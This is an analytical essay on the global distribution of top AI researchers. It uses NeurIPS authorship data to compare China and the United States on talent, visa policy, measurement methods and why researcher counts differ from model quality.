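Henry Paulson took the 2022 results as a sign of American strength. In the Paulson Institute's announcement, he said that in technology "America innovates, China scales, and Europe regulates", and that the best researchers want to work in the most innovative industry. He also warned that the United States could not take its advantage for granted. At the time, 42% of top-tier researchers worked there. In the New York Times story republished by WRAL TechWire, Matt Sheehan similarly credited American leadership in AI to the country's ability to attract and keep people, especially from China.

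This argument became weaker when China became the most common place of work. The remaining evidence for it is that about two thirds of the researchers in the United States in 2025 had taken their first degree in another country, compared with about 3% in China. The Straits Times reports that China has spent two years trying to attract foreign scientists with a new visa and lucrative grants, while the Trump administration has made it harder for American companies to hire them.

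A country that educates more than half the field has less need to recruit abroad, so having few foreign researchers is not necessarily a weakness.

### Chinese strength through training and employment

The same New York Times story reported that China had "by some metrics eclipsed" the United States as a producer of AI talent, having produced 47% of researchers compared with America's 18%. It also said that China lagged in the technology behind chatbots, so the claim about talent was only about education.

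The Economist's 2026 analysis put the Chinese-educated share at 51%. Nine of the ten universities that educated the most authors in the analysis were Chinese, according to 凤凰网's *华盛顿邮报：全球AI精英六成来自中国，最强论文也都出自中国* (2026). Tsinghua educated 4% of authors and MIT 1%. After the Carnegie edition, Stan and others could also point out that China had overtaken the United States as a place of work, by 41% to 34%.

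Much of China's lead in education comes from its size. China awarded about 1.7 million bachelor's degrees in science and engineering in 2020, and the United States about 500,000, a ratio of 3.4 to 1. Among NeurIPS 2025 authors, the ratio of Chinese to American first degrees was 4.4 to 1. China therefore produced only about 30% more top-tier researchers per graduate. The total matters more than the rate for national strength, but the comparison gives little reason to think Chinese universities are several times better at training researchers.

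Some Chinese commentators also reject the broader claim. In 虎嗅网's *中国AI真的超过美国了吗？* (2026), the economist Xi Chunying responds to readers who concluded from two popular charts, one showing MacroPolo's 47%, that China had passed the United States in AI. Xi accepts the trends but points out that where people studied is not the same as where they work, and that neither chart covers chips, computing power or capital.

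### American dependence on Chinese-educated researchers

Chinese-educated researchers make up more than a third of the top-tier researchers working in the United States. Sheehan also stresses American dependence on them, but considers it compatible with American strength. The subtitle of his 2025 article with Zhuang describes "enduring American strength in AI, built on Chinese talent".

Evidence from individual companies varies widely. 凤凰网 cites a leaked list on which half of the first members of Meta's superintelligence laboratory came from China. It also cites The Economist's finding that 15% of the contributors to OpenAI's GPT-5 had at least one degree from a Chinese university. The GPT-5 figure is less than half the NeurIPS share, so a conference sample could overstate how much a particular company depends on Chinese-educated staff. However, the two groups may not be comparable, because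 contributor lists can include engineers and managers as well as researchers.

Many who emphasize this dependence want looser visa rules. Subbarao Kambhampati, an AI professor at Arizona State University, told the New York Times that policymakers who barred Chinese nationals from research would be "shooting themselves in the foot". Kraus (2025) argues in *Trump's Immigration Policies Overlook AI Talent* that the administration has not treated foreign researchers as a priority. The Quincy Institute describes a "capture effect", in which the United States attracts strong foreign students, brings them into its research networks and keeps many of them.

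Others see a security risk in the same numbers. In March 2024, US prosecutors charged a Chinese engineer at Google with trying to transfer AI technology to a company in Beijing that was secretly paying him. Defense officials had previously worried less, partly because researchers published much of their work and few large AI projects used classified data. The Hoover Institution's study of DeepSeek raises a different concern, that researchers gain experience in the United States and legally take it home.

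The share of Chinese-educated researchers can show how much American institutions would lose by excluding them, but not how much risk these researchers pose, because the tracker has no data on theft or on what returning researchers know.

### What if Chinese researchers had to leave?

According to a calculation in Sheehan's 2020 edition, the United States would lose 29% of its top-tier researchers and two-thirds of its lead over China if the government withdrew visas and immigration status from everyone of Chinese origin who studied or worked in the country. MacroPolo also modeled measures limited to students. Removing Chinese students would cut the number of top-tier students in the United States by 32%. Removing all foreign students would cut it by more than 60%, and would cut the country's whole pool of top-tier researchers by nearly 20%.

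MacroPolo assumed that everyone affected would return to the country of their first degree. This affects the result because a researcher who moves from the United States to China reduces the American lead over China by two, while one who moves to Canada reduces it by one. The table shows the result recalculated from the published 2019 shares.

| Where the researchers go | Working in the US | Working in China | US lead | Reduction in lead |
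|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody leaves | 59% | 11% | 48 points | none |
| All go to China | 42% | 28% | 14 points | 71% |
| Ten in thirteen go to China | 42% | 24% | 18 points | 63% |
| All go to other countries | 42% | 11% | 31 points | 35% |

The third row is based on where the thirteen of the 100 researchers in the follow-up who left American institutions went. They left by choice, and some had companies to start or professorships waiting in China. People forced out might be more likely to look for work in Canada, Britain or Singapore, and MacroPolo noted that other countries, including American allies, could absorb them. The two-thirds figure is therefore close to the upper limit. The lower limit, if none of them goes to China, is one-third.

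Even the 29% is an uncertain forecast. The dataset records first degrees, so the figure includes people who have since become American citizens and would not need a visa. American employers could also fill some of the vacancies with researchers from elsewhere. But the calculation leaves out the effect on those who remain, such as professors who would lose their doctoral students.

By 2025, the United States had lost its lead, and China was ahead by 660 researchers in Carnegie's sample. If the roughly 1,250 Chinese-educated researchers in the United States all moved to China, that lead would grow to about 3,160. If they all moved to countries other than China, it would grow to about 1,910.

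### Damien Ma's visa proposal

In a *Washington Post* article in November 2026, Damien Ma called on the United States to revoke the May 2020 presidential order restricting Chinese graduate students. According to 凤凰网's summary, he argued that rapid American progress at the frontier of AI depends heavily on top researchers from China.

If China's retention rate had stayed at its 2022 level of 57%, about 700 more of the Chinese-educated researchers in Carnegie's sample would have worked abroad in 2025. If nearly all of them had gone to the United States, it would have remained the leading place of work, with about 4,200 researchers to China's 3,500.

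Revoking the order would probably recover only some of them, since better jobs in China also persuaded people to stay. Ma's opening example, He Kaiming, shows that the United States can also recruit established researchers. When he came to MIT, he had already co-written a paper on deep residual learning that *Nature* found to be this century's most cited, so a rule on graduate students would not have affected him.

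### Can one conference measure national strength?

NeurIPS is only one conference, and a country could do better or worse at others. Even the NeurIPS results depend on the counting method. Google ranks seventh in Carnegie's 2025 list of institutions but second, behind Tsinghua, in an analysis by AI World that Nikkei Asia cites. A widely shared chart discussed in the South China Morning Post's *'Basically a Chinese racket'* (2026) gives an institution one full point for every paper it appears on, however many co-authors or partners it had.

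The Carnegie Endowment replies that using the same conference each time allows "apples-to-apples comparisons". A fixed method can show a trend even if it gets the level wrong, as long as what it leaves out stays about the same. This assumption is reasonable for the choice of conference, since other sources also show China gaining.

The tracker misses company researchers who do not publish. Both countries have them, but the leading American laboratories now keep much of their work private, while several leading Chinese companies publish theirs. A researcher from Alibaba's Qwen team, for example, led one of the top papers at NeurIPS 2025. If American companies have published less of their work since 2019, that explains some of the fall in the American share.

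Carnegie's shares, applied to all 25,677 authors, put China ahead by about 1,650 people. If American companies kept that many more NeurIPS-level researchers from publishing than Chinese companies did, the true numbers would be equal. That is plausible for 2025. But the United States led by 19 points in 2022 on Carnegie's figures, and secrecy would have to account for several thousand more people to explain the whole shift since then.

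The use of first degrees raises a different problem, because a degree does not establish a person's nationality or loyalty. It works fairly well as a substitute for nationality. Interface's *Talent in, Talent out* (2026), which uses the same rule, cites OECD data showing that only 8% of bachelor's students in member countries study abroad. The place of the degree is exactly what matters for judging a country's universities, but it cannot support a claim about loyalty.

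Counting authors also ignores the quality of their work. In 2025, NeurIPS gave its Test of Time award to a 2015 paper on detecting objects in images, which has more than 56,700 citations (NeurIPS, 2025). The tracker's method would have given that paper's four authors the same weight as any others. To address this, MacroPolo separately counted authors whose papers were selected for oral presentation.

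Citations are another measure of strength, but the evidence conflicts. *New report shows China dominates in AI research* (Ellis, 2025) reports that China receives more than 40% of global citation attention, while MUFG's *The AI Weekly* (2026) says that American patents and publications are cited significantly more. Both could be right if the first is a total and the second is an average per patent or publication.

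The conference's rapid growth also makes comparisons over time harder. Submissions rose 38% in a year to 21,575 in 2025. Nikkei Asia reports that 5,290 were accepted, a rate of 24.5%, which is close to MacroPolo's 25.6% for 2022. Growth at the same rate in every country would not change each country's share, but a surge of submissions from one country could.

### What other counts find

The closest comparison is The Economist's count of NeurIPS papers by the country where the first author works. According to MUFG, the 2025 count was 2,152 papers for China and 1,810 for the United States. China's lead is 19%, the same as in Carnegie's sample. Long author lists on Chinese papers cannot explain this lead, since each paper is counted once. However, first authors are often doctoral students, so the count still favors countries with many students.

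Digital Science, a research technology company, uses a much broader database of publications and finds a far larger gap. Its 2025 report counted 30,000 active AI researchers in China. Future Campus' *China Has AI Lift Off* gives the report's other totals as 20,000 in the European Union and 10,000 in the United States. 凤凰网 quotes newer figures of 51,000 for China and 14,000 for the United States. China's 70% increase in so short a time may partly reflect a change in definition or coverage.

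China's advantage therefore seems to shrink as the group becomes more selective. China has more than three times as many active researchers as the United States in the Digital Science data, but only about 1.2 times as many at NeurIPS. The United States was still ahead in 2022 among researchers with oral papers. These figures come from different years and methods, so the comparison is only rough.

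Data on the wider workforce can't settle the question. Interface, a European think tank, analyzed professional profiles of more than 1.6 million people and found that the United States had the most AI researchers and engineers, though its lead was narrowing. But Interface left out China's domestic workforce because the data were poor. Its results also differ from the tracker's on India: the Indian-educated share of the American AI workforce rose from 15.6% to 19.0% in a year, while Carnegie found India supplying a smaller share of NeurIPS authors. The tracker evidently misses many of the engineers who build and run AI products.

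Stanford's 2026 AI Index contradicts Digital Science's conclusion, saying that the United States has the most AI researchers and developers "by far", as Fortune (2026) reports. The Index counts developers as well as researchers, which may explain some of the difference. It also found that the number of AI scholars moving to the United States had fallen 89% since 2017, and 80% in the past year, though more were still arriving than leaving. Those figures imply that arrivals had fallen by about 45% before the final year.

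### Why researcher counts and model quality diverge

The United States still has the best AI models, but its lead is short. In July 2026, Yang Zhilin's company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which reviewers ranked alongside the leading OpenAI and Anthropic models, according to The Straits Times' *Why the US is losing Chinese AI stars* (2026). In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), Sebastian Raschka calculated that K3's successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available American models on December 3. In October, the research group Epoch AI estimated that open models were six to seven months behind in cybersecurity. Neither comparison includes models that companies keep for internal use.

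China has slightly more top-tier researchers than the United States, but its models aren't ahead, and money is one reason. American private investment in AI reached $285.9 billion in 2025, and China's was $12.4 billion. That is about $33 million per NeurIPS author in the United States and $1.2 million in China, based on estimated author counts. These figures leave out government spending, which would narrow the gap, but private money pays for most of the computing power behind the leading American models.

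American export controls add to the difference by restricting Chinese companies' access to the most advanced chips. In commentary summarized in UDLAP's *China is running multiple AI races*, Kyle Chan of Brookings argues that Chinese companies have concentrated on efficiency, widespread adoption and building AI into physical products. American companies have spent hundreds of billions of dollars on data centers. A researcher with too few chips may still write an excellent conference paper but be unable to train the strongest model.

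Leading models also come from small groups, so a few strong teams can put a country near the front even if it doesn't have many researchers overall. DeepSeek's seven main papers name 356 people, while Carnegie's shares imply more than 10,000 NeurIPS authors in China, most of whom work on other subjects.

Published research also benefits countries other than the one that employs the researchers. An American company can use a method invented at Tsinghua, and a Chinese company can use one from Stanford. Methods that companies keep secret are more likely to give them an advantage, but those methods don't appear in conference papers.

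Today's researcher numbers may matter more for future models than for current ones, since many NeurIPS authors are students who have not yet led a project. If so, China's larger intake would bring it closer to the frontier over the next decade, unless a lack of chips or money keeps those researchers from training large models.
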